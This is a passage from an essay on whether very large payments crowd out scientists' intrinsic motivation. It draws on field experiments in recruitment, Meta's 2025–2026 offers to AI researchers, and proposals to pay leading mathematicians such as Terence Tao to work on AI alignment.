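The prize money is a less likely explanation, because it is only about 15,000 Canadian dollars. The medal can also lead to better-paid jobs, and a richer mathematician might choose to work less. But wealth alone doesn't explain why she would choose harder and less familiar problems, unless it makes her feel secure enough to take risks. In that case, the freedom that money or fame gave her changed her work.

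Freedom explains medalists' move to new topics better than lost interest does. A mathematician who was tired of mathematics would have little reason to learn a new branch of it, especially when she could have published more by staying in her old field. She may have tired of her old problems, but people also leave problems they still like in order to try something they had never dared to. Publication records show that medalists changed topic and wrote fewer papers, but not how they felt about the topics they left.

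Prizes don't always reduce output. In 2014 Ho Fai Chan, Bruno Frey and colleagues compared economists who had received the John Bates Clark Medal or a fellowship of the Econometric Society with other economists who had similar records. The recipients later published more and were cited more. The economists may have used their new status to get better collaborators and students, while the mathematicians used theirs to explore. The results may also differ because the studies constructed their comparison groups differently.

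If the foundation gives the mathematician five million dollars without conditions, she might publish less while she learns something new, as the medalists did. A funder that counted her papers after two years would probably think it had made a mistake, even though she might be doing what it had hoped for. But the medalists chose their new topics themselves, and with the same freedom she might leave prime numbers for geometry and never look at alignment.

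## Experiments on who applies and what a high offer signals

A foundation that lets its scientists choose their own topics can do little to redirect them later, so much depends on who accepts its offer. Higher pay might attract more capable people, people who care less about the work, or both, even if it doesn't change any individual's interest. Economists have tested this in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia by randomly varying what people in different places learned about a job before they applied.

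### Higher salaries in Mexico

In 2011 the Mexican government wanted to hire 350 people to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. Their job would be to find out which public services people lacked and press for them. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports an experiment built into this recruitment drive. The salary was 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. The advertisement didn't mention pay. Callers learned the salary from an operator after they had registered, and then decided whether to come to a three-hour exam.

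| | 3,750 pesos | 5,000 pesos |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per site | 18.1 | 22.8 (could be chance) |
| Monthly pay in previous job (pesos) | 3,480 | 4,299 |
| Score on an intelligence test (out of 12) | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Had volunteered in the past year | 71% | 70% |
| Had done charity work in the past year | 61% | 51% |
| Took the job when selected | 43% | 58% |

The higher salary attracted applicants who had previously earned more and did better on the intelligence test. They also scored slightly higher, by 0.09 standard deviations, on a questionnaire about their commitment to public service. But applicants for a government job have a reason to exaggerate that commitment, and fewer of those offered the higher salary said they had done charity work. The results are fairly good evidence that the higher salary didn't drive motivated people away, but weak evidence that it attracted more of them.

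Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that the people who care most about public service may also have the best alternatives. Suppose an engineer values serving the public at 1,000 pesos a month and could earn 5,500 elsewhere. She would refuse a public job at 3,750 but accept one at 5,000. A clerk who values public service at 200 pesos and could earn 3,500 elsewhere would accept either salary. An employer offering the lower salary would lose the engineer, who is both more committed and more able than the clerk.

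Higher pay also made up for unattractive features of the job. About 80% of the selected candidates whom recruiters reached accepted a post less than 100 kilometres from home at either salary. For posts more than 200 kilometres away, about 80% accepted at the higher salary but only 25% at the lower one. For a mathematician, the unattractive feature might be leaving a problem she has worked on for years.

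Dal Bó and colleagues did not measure how well the recruits later did the job. Only 14% of the applicants had a job when they applied, so the experiment also provides little evidence about people who would have to leave a good job.

### Advertised earnings in Uganda

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) reports an experiment in which the promise of higher earnings did discourage public-spirited applicants. BRAC, a large development organisation, was recruiting women in rural Uganda as health promoters, who would visit households, give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. They received no salary but could earn money by selling soap, salt and simple medicines.

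An earlier version of the study, in Deserranno (2015), *Essays in Development Economics*, describes the three leaflets that BRAC used. Existing promoters earned from 7,000 to 200,000 Ugandan shillings a month (about $2 to $59), with an average of 30,000. Depending on their village, women read that promoters earned "at least" 7,000, an average of 30,000, or "up to" 200,000. All three statements were true, and the job was the same everywhere.

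Deserranno first showed the leaflets to women in a separate set of villages and asked half of them what they thought of the job. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, 40% of those who saw the lowest figure thought that promoters worked mainly for private goals such as earning money rather than to improve health, compared with 47% of those who saw the highest figure.

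In the villages where BRAC was hiring, the highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. Women who had never volunteered in the health sector were three times as likely to apply when they saw the highest figure, but women who had volunteered were 36% less likely to. Deserranno also gave the 301 women BRAC hired a chance to donate privately to a health charity, and those who had seen the highest figure gave 55% less than those who had seen the lowest.

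Women recruited with the highest advertised pay were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Deserranno found that this gap shrank by 40% after she controlled for how public-spirited the women were. Disappointment may explain part of the rest, since most of them must have earned far less than the advertised 200,000 shillings. An employer who advertised high pay and then paid it might therefore lose fewer people.

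The women recruited with the lowest earnings figure did more checks before and after births and got better performance ratings. BRAC has since changed its recruitment to stress that the job is a form of volunteering and play down the earnings.

### Career prospects in Zambia

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) varied the career prospects advertised to applicants rather than the pay. In 2010 the Zambian government was creating a new kind of community health worker, and the researchers randomly assigned one of two recruitment posters to each of 48 districts. One read, "Want to serve your community?" and listed benefits such as helping family and neighbours stay healthy. The other advertised the chance to "gain skills and boost your career" and mentioned later jobs such as nurse and clinical officer. Neither poster stated a salary, which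 the government had not yet set.

Ashraf and colleagues start by observing that able people usually have better-paid alternatives, so those who apply for a modest job must care about it. As an invented example, suppose the job's value to an applicant is its pay and prospects plus how much they care about helping, measured from 0 to 2.

| Ability | What she could get elsewhere | How much she must care to apply if pay and prospects are worth 2 | The same if they are worth 3 |
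|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| High | 5 | Doesn't apply | 2 |

Better prospects attract people of low and middle ability who care less, so the average applicant may become less caring. But the most able applicant cares as much as anyone can, with or without the better prospects. An employer who hires at random may therefore get staff who care less, while one who hires the most able applicants gets more able staff who care just as much.

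The results broadly fit this account. The career poster attracted applicants with better exam grades, and 25% of them hoped for a higher post in the health service, compared with 19% of the other applicants. Its average applicant was somewhat less public-spirited, though this difference could be due to chance. The applicants with the best grades at each health post showed no such difference, and the hiring panels mostly chose able people.

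The recruits then trained together for a year, and all learned about the same career opportunities. Differences in their later work should therefore reflect who had applied, rather than what each person could gain by working hard. Those recruited with the career poster visited 29% more households than the other recruits, held twice as many community meetings, and were no more likely to leave. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of children under five who were underweight was 25% lower. By 2019, only five of the 307 recruits across both groups had applied for the professional training that promotion requires.

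This is the best evidence from the three countries that an extrinsic reward can improve who does a job, because Ashraf and colleagues followed the effect through to patients. But the effect may not extend to very large sums. In the invented example, if pay and prospects were worth 5, the most able person would apply even if she didn't care at all, so her ability would no longer be a sign that she cared.

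### Why the results differ

Deserranno attributes the difference to what candidates already knew. In Mexico and Zambia, they were applying to their own government for salaried jobs with one main kind of task. The Ugandan women had no experience of BRAC in their villages and couldn't tell how much of the job was selling soap and how much was looking after mothers, so they took high earnings as a sign that it was mostly selling.

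Unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference, because the Zambian job was new too. What people could infer about the work from the reward seems to matter more. A health worker who hopes to become a nurse still expects to look after patients, so the career poster gave a caring person little reason not to apply. In Mexico, candidates read a description of the job before they heard the salary, and they could learn little about the daily work from a difference of 1,250 pesos.

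How employers chose among applicants may also have contributed. BRAC usually had only two or three women to choose from, all from the same local microfinance group and with similar education. The Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people for each post, so they could pick the most able. A proper test would offer everyone the same pay and randomly vary how much they learn about the work, which none of these experiments did.

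If the explanation is right, a foundation could do more harm by describing the work vaguely than by offering a high salary. A mathematician who hears only that someone will pay five million dollars for "AI work" may imagine spending three years improving a company's product. If the foundation described the problem in detail and said who would own the results, she would have less reason to guess what the work is like from the pay.

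### What a candidate infers from the amount

A large payment can also suggest that something is wrong with the job. In three experiments published in 2010, Cynthia Cryder and her colleagues described potentially risky research studies and varied the payment offered. People who saw higher payments thought the studies were riskier and spent longer reading about the risks. They were still more willing to take part, because the higher payment made up for the additional risk they perceived. By contrast, the Swiss residents who refused nuclear waste became less willing to accept it when offered money.

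The experiments suggest that people see a high payment as a warning but don't necessarily act on it. However, a study usually takes hours or days, and people know that ethics committees have reviewed it. A scientist who changes field has no such protection and more to lose, so suspicion might affect her decision more.

In one experiment, the economist Sandro Ambuehl offered people either a small or a much larger sum to eat insects, and let them choose between a video that encouraged them to do it and one that discouraged them. Those offered more money were more likely to choose the encouraging video. Ambuehl shows that a rational person could make the same choice, so it doesn't necessarily mean they were talking themselves into it.

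Suppose three years of alignment research would be worth $1 million to the mathematician if it suited her, and as bad as losing $3 million if it didn't. The table shows what each mistake would cost her.

| Offer | Refusing work that would have suited her | Accepting work that doesn't suit her |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $2.5 million | $3.5 million | $0.5 million |
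| $5 million | $6 million | Nothing: she still gains $2 million |

With the smallest offer, she should worry most about accepting by mistake, so she should talk to someone who left the field unhappy. If even he recommends the work, she can accept with confidence. With $2.5 million, she should worry more about refusing by mistake, so she should talk to an enthusiast. If even the enthusiast has doubts, she can safely refuse.

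With $5 million she is better off accepting the offer no matter what she hears, so she has no financial reason to ask anyone. This is a disadvantage of very large offers unrelated to crowding out. The foundation might hire someone who never liked the work and later conclude that its money had destroyed her interest. It could reduce this risk by paying her to spend a month on the problem before she decides.

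### What other people infer

Employers often assume that someone who cares about pay cares less about the work. In *Motivation Purity Bias* (2020), Rellie Derfler-Rozin and Marko Pitesa found that people judged job candidates who expressed an interest in pay or benefits to be less intrinsically motivated, and were less inclined to hire them, even though the candidates had given no sign of disliking the work.

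In Sauermann and Cohen's survey, scientists' interest in salary was almost unrelated to their interest in intellectual challenge, so a foundation that assumed scientists who ask about pay care less about the work would often be wrong. It would also mainly penalise candour, since a scientist who asks about her pension may care about the problem as much as one who has learned not to ask until she has a contract.

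The reaction can be harsher when the work is supposed to do good. George Newman and Daylian Cain call this "tainted altruism" in a 2014 paper. In one of their experiments, some participants read about a man who volunteered at a homeless shelter to win the affection of a woman who worked there. Others read that he had helped at a coffee shop for the same reason. Participants thought worse of him when he helped at the shelter, even though only the shelter work helped the homeless.

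Newman and Cain argue that people compare the man at the shelter with someone who helps selflessly, but don't think to compare the man at the coffee shop with anyone better. In another experiment, people thought better of a company that profited from a charitable campaign when reminded that it could have given nothing. In Bénabou and Tirole's reputation model, a reward makes observers less sure that someone is public-spirited. With tainted altruism, observers can even end up preferring someone who did no good.

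A mathematician who earns five million dollars working on alignment might therefore attract more criticism than a colleague who earns it at a hedge fund. Her critics would compare her with a scientist who would have done the work for an ordinary salary. If she would otherwise have gone to a hedge fund, the foundation might soften the criticism by saying so. But participants in these experiments judged strangers from a few sentences, and her colleagues would know much more about her.

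People also tend to overestimate how much money motivates others. The psychologist Chip Heath called this the extrinsic incentives bias in 1999. He cited a survey of prospective law students in which almost two-thirds said they were drawn to law because it interested them, but only about one in eight thought this was true of their peers. Most thought their peers wanted the money. In Heath's own research, business students predicted what motivated customer-service staff at a bank, and they gave extrinsic rewards more weight than the staff did.

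These comparisons rely on self-reports, and some people may not like to admit that they want money. Sara Rynes, Barry Gerhart and Kathleen Minette argued in 2004 that pay affects people's behaviour more than their answers to surveys suggest. The gap Heath found may therefore arise partly because people overestimate how much others care about money and partly because they understate how much they care about it themselves.

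This should make a foundation cautious about advisers who predict how leading scientists would respond to an offer. An adviser who says anyone will move for five million dollars may be making the mistake Heath describes. But asking the scientists could produce the opposite error, because some who say money doesn't matter will change their minds once they have a contract in front of them. The foundation would learn more from making a few real offers than from asking either group.

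### An offer to a named person

When a foundation approaches a mathematician by name, she doesn't have to see an advertisement and decide to apply, so much of what happened in Uganda can't happen to her. The foundation is in the position of the Zambian panels, but it knows much more about the person it is hiring because it has already judged her ability from her published work. It may know less about whether she cares about alignment. If it offers her five million dollars and a hedge fund would pay three million, her acceptance won't show whether she does.

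She is also likely to infer less from the pay offered than a woman in rural Uganda who had never met anyone from BRAC. She can ask the foundation why it is offering so much, and a good answer might be that it wants her in particular. Because the foundation brings up the money, she avoids the penalty that Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa found for candidates who bring it up themselves.

The sums in the recruitment experiments were also modest. The highest figure in Uganda was only slightly more than the 175,000 shillings a month that women there typically earned from their main work, and the higher Mexican salary was a third more than the lower one. Neither experiment is a sound basis for predicting the effect of 25 years' salary. The finding more likely to apply elsewhere is that people use pay to guess what a job is like when they have little other information.

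That finding applies best to people the foundation never approached. A doctoral student who reads in the news that a mathematician got five million dollars to work on alignment may know almost nothing else about the field. If she wants work that helps people, she may conclude that alignment is for those who want to get rich. The Ugandan volunteers seem to have made a similar inference when they took high pay as a sign that the health promoter's job was mostly selling soap.

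## Very large pay offers to AI researchers, 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, offered some AI researchers many times the five million dollars in the mathematician's case. The offers were part of a hiring campaign rather than an experiment, and most of the details come from anonymous sources or executives with an interest in the outcome. But the people Meta approached were leaders in their field, unlike almost everyone in the studies of pay.

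### What Meta offered

Meta had fallen behind its competitors in AI, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was setting up a group called Meta Superintelligence Labs to catch up. Jackson (2025), in *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’*, reports that Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and put Scale's 28-year-old co-founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the group. Zuckerberg then tried to recruit researchers from other companies, especially OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

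The best-known figure came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said on his brother's podcast in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) quotes him as saying that the yearly pay on offer was even higher. Altman added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted.

Meta disputed this. *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, accused Altman of dishonesty at a staff meeting whose contents leaked. But Bosworth conceded part of the claim. The technology writer M. G. Siegler quotes him as saying that Meta had a few leadership roles to fill and that those people "do command a premium". Bosworth said the $100 million was a mixture of different things, not a signing bonus. *Former OpenAI researcher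 Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (Gerut, 2025) reports that Lucas Beyer, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Meta, also disputed the claim about a signing bonus.

Both executives had reasons to misrepresent the offers. If OpenAI's staff believed that Meta was offering $100 million bonuses, a researcher offered $10 million might feel slighted. Bosworth was speaking to employees who might wonder why newcomers earned so much more than they did. In both accounts, Meta offered very large packages to at least a few people.

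Their disagreement about the form of the money matters more for crowding out than the exact amount. Unlike a signing bonus, a package spread over several years usually depends on staying, and often on results or the share price. Ruoming Pang, who had run the team building Apple's AI models, joined Meta in July 2025 for a reported $200 million or more over several years. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* (2026) reports that the money depended on his meeting specific milestones. Despite its size, such a package is closer to a bonus for each result than to a gift.

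### Missionaries and mercenaries

Within two weeks of the podcast, Fortune (2025) named four OpenAI researchers whom Meta had hired: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Nusca and Sternlicht (2025) concluded in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* that Altman seemed to have been at least partly wrong. Jackson reported at least nine departures by 2 July.

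Altman's claim is hard to test, because he could always say that anyone who left was not among the best. But The Decoder's *Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives* (2025) quotes an OpenAI engineer, Cheng Lu, who called the departures a "huge loss" in a tweet that has since disappeared. Later in July, Zuckerberg picked Zhao for a leading role in the new group.

Altman responded to the departures in a message to his researchers, which Wired obtained and Wilkins quotes in *Behind the Scenes, Sam Altman Is Absolutely Furious*. Altman admitted that Meta had hired "a few great people" but said it had to go a long way down its list to get them. He said he was proud of how much people in the industry cared about their mission, though there would always be some mercenaries, and he predicted that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He also told staff that OpenAI was reviewing pay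 for the whole research organisation and that its stock had much more room to rise than Meta's.

If Altman meant that people who care about the mission do better research, he offered no evidence for it. His contrast also implies that a researcher is either a missionary or a mercenary, but Sauermann and Cohen found that scientists who cared more about salary cared no less about intellectual challenge. And Altman's remark about the stock was an appeal to money. If a researcher stayed because she believed that remark, she would look like a missionary to her colleagues even though she had stayed for money she expected to make later.

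The pay review is consistent with Altman still believing in the mission. He said the increases would be fair and would not go only to the people Meta had targeted, which is a sensible policy even for a company that expects to lose few people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had a similar concern but refused to match Meta's offers. OODA Loop reports that he thought matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. Both men were worried about the colleagues of people who received offers, and experiments on crowding out seldom include such colleagues. A researcher who was content with her salary may become less content when a colleague gets fifty times as much, even if her own pay stays the same.

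### What a refusal shows

Some of the people Meta wanted turned it down. Zuckerberg asked Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, what it would take to hire him. According to Keegan, Zuckerberg suggested a couple of hundred million dollars, or even a billion, and Chen declined. This happened in conversation, so Chen's refusal is only moderate evidence of what he would have done with a firm offer.

The most famous refusal came from Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*, report that after Murati declined to sell the company to Meta, Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. He offered Tulloch a package that could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Tulloch turned it down,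 and at that point none of his colleagues had left either.

A Meta spokesman called this description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depended on the share price rising. Even the anonymous sources said that reaching $1.5 billion would take top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance. We don't know how much Tulloch could have counted on, but it may have been far less than $1.5 billion.

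Leaving would probably also have meant giving up a valuable stake in Thinking Machines, since co-founders normally own a share of their company and investors had just put $2 billion into this one. Someone in that position might refuse a billion dollars even if she cared only about money. Suppose Meta promises her $200 million for staying six years and another $800 million if its share price rises sharply, which she thinks is 25% likely. To accept, she must give up 5% of her startup, which she thinks will either be worth $50 billion or fail.

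| | Average value of Meta's offer | Average value of her stake | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup has a 20% chance | $400 million | $500 million | Refuses |
| Startup has a 10% chance | $400 million | $250 million | Accepts |

If the researcher becomes less hopeful about the startup between August and October, she will refuse the offer in August and accept the same terms in October, even though she cares about money just as much as before. A cautious person might take the guaranteed $200 million in both cases.

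Tulloch did join Meta in October 2025. Thinking Machines said he had left for "personal reasons", according to Reuters. The terms of his new contract are not public, as NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* points out, so he may have got more or less than the first offer. His view of the startup may also have changed, or he may have wanted to return to Meta, where he had spent years before he went to OpenAI.

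An older email suggests that pay had mattered to Tulloch before. In 2016 OpenAI's Greg Brockman tried to hire him from Facebook, where he was earning $800,000 a year. OpenAI was offering new recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about such a large pay cut. Tulloch didn't join until seven years later, when the company was worth far more. Jin and Hagey's account of the email is better evidence of his motives than his refusal in 2025, because Brockman was describing a negotiation in private. But the email gives only Brockman's impression, and Tulloch may have stressed the pay cut to get a better offer.

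People at OpenAI who turned Meta down gave reasons unrelated to pay. According to Jin and Hagey's sources, they thought OpenAI was closest to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most tasks), preferred a smaller company, and didn't want their work to serve a business that depends on advertising. These may well have been their real reasons, but many of them probably also held OpenAI stock. Bosworth said OpenAI was making counter-offers, so a researcher who expected it to match part of Meta's offer could refuse Meta and still end up richer.

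Having doubts about Meta is also different from being indifferent to money. A researcher who refuses $100 million from Meta because she dislikes advertising might accept a much smaller offer from a foundation with no advertising business.

### What an early exit shows

Pang left Meta for OpenAI in February 2026, after about seven months. Tulloch told colleagues in September 2026 that he was leaving, about eleven months after he arrived. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch had waited until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and AI assistant. His reason for leaving and his next employer are unknown.

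Crowding out is a poor explanation for Pang's move. Someone who has lost interest in the work but still wants the money would probably stay until the last payment and then do something else. Pang left with most of his package presumably still unpaid, and Observer (2026) predicted that he would do the same kind of work at OpenAI. Outlook Business reports that he had told colleagues he was happy at Meta, and that OpenAI had pursued him for months. He may have left for more money, though OpenAI didn't disclose what it paid him, or for a better position or colleagues he preferred.

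Tulloch's case is harder to interpret. He may have delayed his exit because he cared about the launch, felt he owed it to his team, or was due a payment around that time. If he now leaves AI research altogether, lost interest will become a more plausible explanation, but an enormous income would also make it easier to do something he had always wanted to do.

Short stays were common even among researchers with no reported huge pay offer. Ethan Knight spent only a few weeks at Meta before moving to OpenAI, according to Observer. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI in early 2026, and joined Meta that August. When several rich companies want the same few people, those people will change jobs often, whether or not their interest in the work changes.

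A researcher's exit may also be the company's choice. In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, an AI security startup, and let them go about four months later. Asianet Newsable's *META Parts Ways With Virtue AI Hires* quotes Meta's explanation, "clashing work styles".

### The people who stayed

Newspapers report record offers, refusals and sudden departures, but rarely report that a researcher accepted a good offer and was still at the company a year later. Suppose a company hires 50 researchers on very large pay packages, and 45 of them stay and do good work. If the press covers only the five who leave and two others who turned down offers, readers will know of seven cases, and in all seven the money will seem to have failed to attract or keep the researcher.

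Daniel Gross is one of the recruits who stayed at Meta. He left his post as chief executive of the startup Safe Superintelligence to join in mid-2025, and Mint's *Who is Santosh Janardhan?* (2026) still lists him as a vice-president. Gross was mainly a manager, though, so his case is weak evidence about researchers.

Figures for whole laboratories avoid the bias towards dramatic cases, but they measure something else.

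| Laboratory | Share of staff hired from 2021 to early 2023 who stayed two years | Researchers and engineers hired for each one who left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The retention rates come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, and the hiring dates come from TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The two years ended before Meta made its largest offers, and Meta's figure covers the whole company. SignalFire (2026) left Meta out of its analysis of AI laboratories because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately.

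*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the hiring ratios, which come from the data company Zeki. They are more recent but don't show how long people stay. If two laboratories each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year, they have the same departure rate, but if one hires 200 people that year and the other 2,000, their ratios will be 2 and 20. Anthropic's high ratio must partly reflect its growth, because its research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year. Neither set of figures tracks the people who accepted Meta's largest packages.

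Zeki also tracked where people went when they left DeepMind in the past year. A quarter chose Anthropic, which had refused to match Meta's offers, and 21% chose Meta. Those who chose Anthropic may not have put its mission above money, because its stock might become very valuable when the company goes public. Current and former staff told Nolan that people had left for reasons including cash, stock, low morale and frustration with Google's position in AI. DeepMind had also begun to hold back some papers for six months and to concentrate on its commercial models. A researcher who joined to publish may then leave even if her pay and her interest in science haven't changed.

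### The same work for a different employer

These cases support only modest conclusions. Very large packages helped Meta hire some leading researchers, though it also offered them computing power and senior roles. Such sums didn't persuade Chen or, at first, Tulloch, and they didn't keep Pang or Tulloch at Meta for even a year. Nobody measured how interested any of these people were in their work before or after the offers, so the cases can't show whether the money crowded out their motivation.

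Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button*, written in July 2025, suggested that Zuckerberg was right to bet that even researchers committed to a mission would leave for enough money. Jin and Hagey's article, a month later, described how little his money could achieve. Both articles covered the same hiring campaign, and each named people whose cases supported its conclusion.

Nearly all of the recruits were also moving within their own field. Pang had built AI models at Apple before he went to Meta, and most of the others had done similar work at OpenAI or another laboratory. They could immediately use what they already knew, and their job was still mostly to make AI systems more capable. The mathematician would have to change subject as well as employer, which Myers's study of research grants suggests is expensive. Meta's offers don't show how much more it would cost to persuade her.

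## The proposal to pay leading scientists to work on AI alignment

The mathematician's five-million-dollar offer resembles a real proposal. Greg Colbourn's *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (2023), written between November 2021 and November 2022, suggested paying outstanding scientists about that much to work on alignment for a year. The offer would be by invitation only, open to anyone with a Fields Medal, or to anyone whom leading alignment researchers would pick for a "dream team" and who was unlikely to take up the subject otherwise. Contracts could be as short as three months and payments as high as a billion dollars.

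Colbourn wanted a leading university or institute to lend the fellowship its prestige. Fellows could work from home and treat the year as a sabbatical. They wouldn't have to publish, but they would discuss their work in confidence with a panel. The fellowship might also compensate employers. His example was $5 million for the University of California, Los Angeles, alongside $10 million for Terence Tao, a Fields medallist there who is mentioned in most discussions of the idea.

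The pay would depend on taking part but not on results. Colbourn suggests starting with a two-week retreat at which scientists would read about alignment for a week and then talk to researchers in the field. Those who showed real interest by the end would get the long fellowship. This condition is more troublesome, because a scientist who found the subject dull would lose five million dollars by saying so. The funder could instead promise the fellowship before the retreat and let her decide whether to take it, although for that much money she might accept work she disliked.

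Colbourn approached people and organisations privately, but none of them took the idea on. He told a reader that several large AI safety funders knew about it but weren't keen enough to try even the retreat, probably because they feared the downsides. He was about to publish the proposal in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to AI safety, and Colbourn thought it inappropriate to talk about spending so much just then. By the time he published, in March 2023, he considered a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI more urgent. He later became much more sceptical that such a fellowship would succeed.

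Two arrangements from 2025 share parts of Colbourn's design without the huge salary. In one, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, recommended a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for alignment research led by Scott Aaronson, a prominent theorist of quantum computing. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists the grant as $1.65 million over three years. Aaronson writes in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that it will pay for a group of students and postdocs. The grant averages $550,000 a year for the group, about a ninth of what Colbourn would pay one person.

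The other is at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit. Aaronson reports in *Theory and AI Alignment* that ARC was offering ten-week visiting positions in late 2025 and hoped to hire the visitors who were a good fit. The visits serve as a trial period, much like Colbourn's retreat, but ARC was looking mainly for graduate students and postdocs rather than Fields medallists.

### Whether money would persuade them

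Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, had already asked about hiring someone like Tao. P., a user of the discussion site LessWrong, quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky says his advisers all claimed that people at Tao's level won't work for money on problems that don't interest them. Yudkowsky added that payment hadn't worked particularly well with university professors either, but the comment doesn't describe those attempts. He would gladly have paid Tao if Tao had wanted the job.

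The advisers may have meant that such people would refuse, or that they would accept and then do little of value. Neither would be crowding out, because these people had no interest in alignment for payment to undermine. A refusal would suggest a very strong taste for science, and a year of half-hearted work would show that paying someone to work on a problem doesn't necessarily make her curious about it.

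Colbourn replies that the claim is largely untested, since many people say they aren't motivated by money but few have had to turn down a hundred million dollars for a few months of harmless work. He adds that money can pay for more than personal luxuries. If a postdoc in number theory costs $100,000 a year, the mathematician's five million dollars could fund 50 years of other people's work on prime numbers, ignoring tax, in exchange for one year of her own. She could then accept without caring about either alignment or luxury. But someone who sees alignment as a way to raise funds for number theory may not think about it in the shower, which is the kind of attention the fellowship is supposed to buy.

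Colbourn also hopes that a large enough offer would make people curious. They might read a few papers to decide whether to accept, and become absorbed in a problem. This is plausible for some people.

Little is recorded about attempts to recruit Tao. In 2022 P. drafted an email asking him to work on alignment and asked whether anyone had already tried. Somebody with a better chance of success was apparently about to contact Tao. When another user later asked for news, nobody in the discussion had reported a result. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said on a podcast that he would want Tao on a team of top scientists once very powerful AI was near, but this was not a job offer.

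P.'s draft offered no money, but some readers found it controlling. One objected that it was pushy, ignored Tao's curiosity, and treated him as someone who takes orders from important people. A funder who wrote to the mathematician in the same tone could put her off the subject before she read about the salary.

The advisers' claim seems too strong, because some very good mathematicians do leave pure mathematics for well-paid jobs in finance. According to a commenter in the same discussion, Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve a famous problem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, left an associate professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Colbourn adds that the fund's founder, Jim Simons, recruited what amounted to a leading mathematics department.

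Their motives are harder to determine. Colbourn admits that he doesn't know whether they wanted the money for themselves, and the commenter can't say how much it mattered in any one case. The work may have appealed to them too. A trading model makes or loses money fairly quickly, so a mathematician at a hedge fund can find out whether her idea was any good, whereas in alignment she may never find out.

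The Chinese technology company Huawei has reportedly recruited four Fields medallists, including Laurent Lafforgue. Colbourn notes that all four are still working on subjects close to their earlier research. If so, Huawei hired them without changing their topics, as the advisers would have predicted. The case also fits Myers's finding that changing a scientist's topic is expensive. But these reports are second-hand, and they don't include what Huawei pays or whether it ever asked the medallists to change topics. The company may have wanted them to keep doing what they were best at.

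### What persuaded Scott Aaronson

Aaronson's case is much better documented, because he has written about it for years. In 2022 readers of his blog asked what it would take for him to work on alignment. In *OpenAI!*, Aaronson recalls replying that it wasn't mostly about money. He would need a technical question, even a small one, that he could hope to answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He said he had a terrible record of working on things merely because he felt he should. According to the commenter who mentioned Kumar, Aaronson had also named a price of $500,000 for a year's leave. The two answers are compatible, because a professor on leave needs an income but also needs a research idea, which the income won't provide.

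Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and asked Aaronson whether he was serious. Aaronson joined OpenAI that June for a year, which he later extended to two. He worked mostly from home in Texas and kept 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre and his students.

Colbourn concludes that a serious offer was all it took to get Aaronson to work on alignment. In Aaronson's account, the offer mattered less. He first had intensive conversations with Leike and others, and he was already receptive because of two developments that paying him in 2012 would not have produced. His former student Paul Christiano had begun to build a mathematical theory of alignment, which gave a theorist something to work on. OpenAI had also released the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, which made the danger seem less like science fiction and allowed researchers to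 test their ideas.

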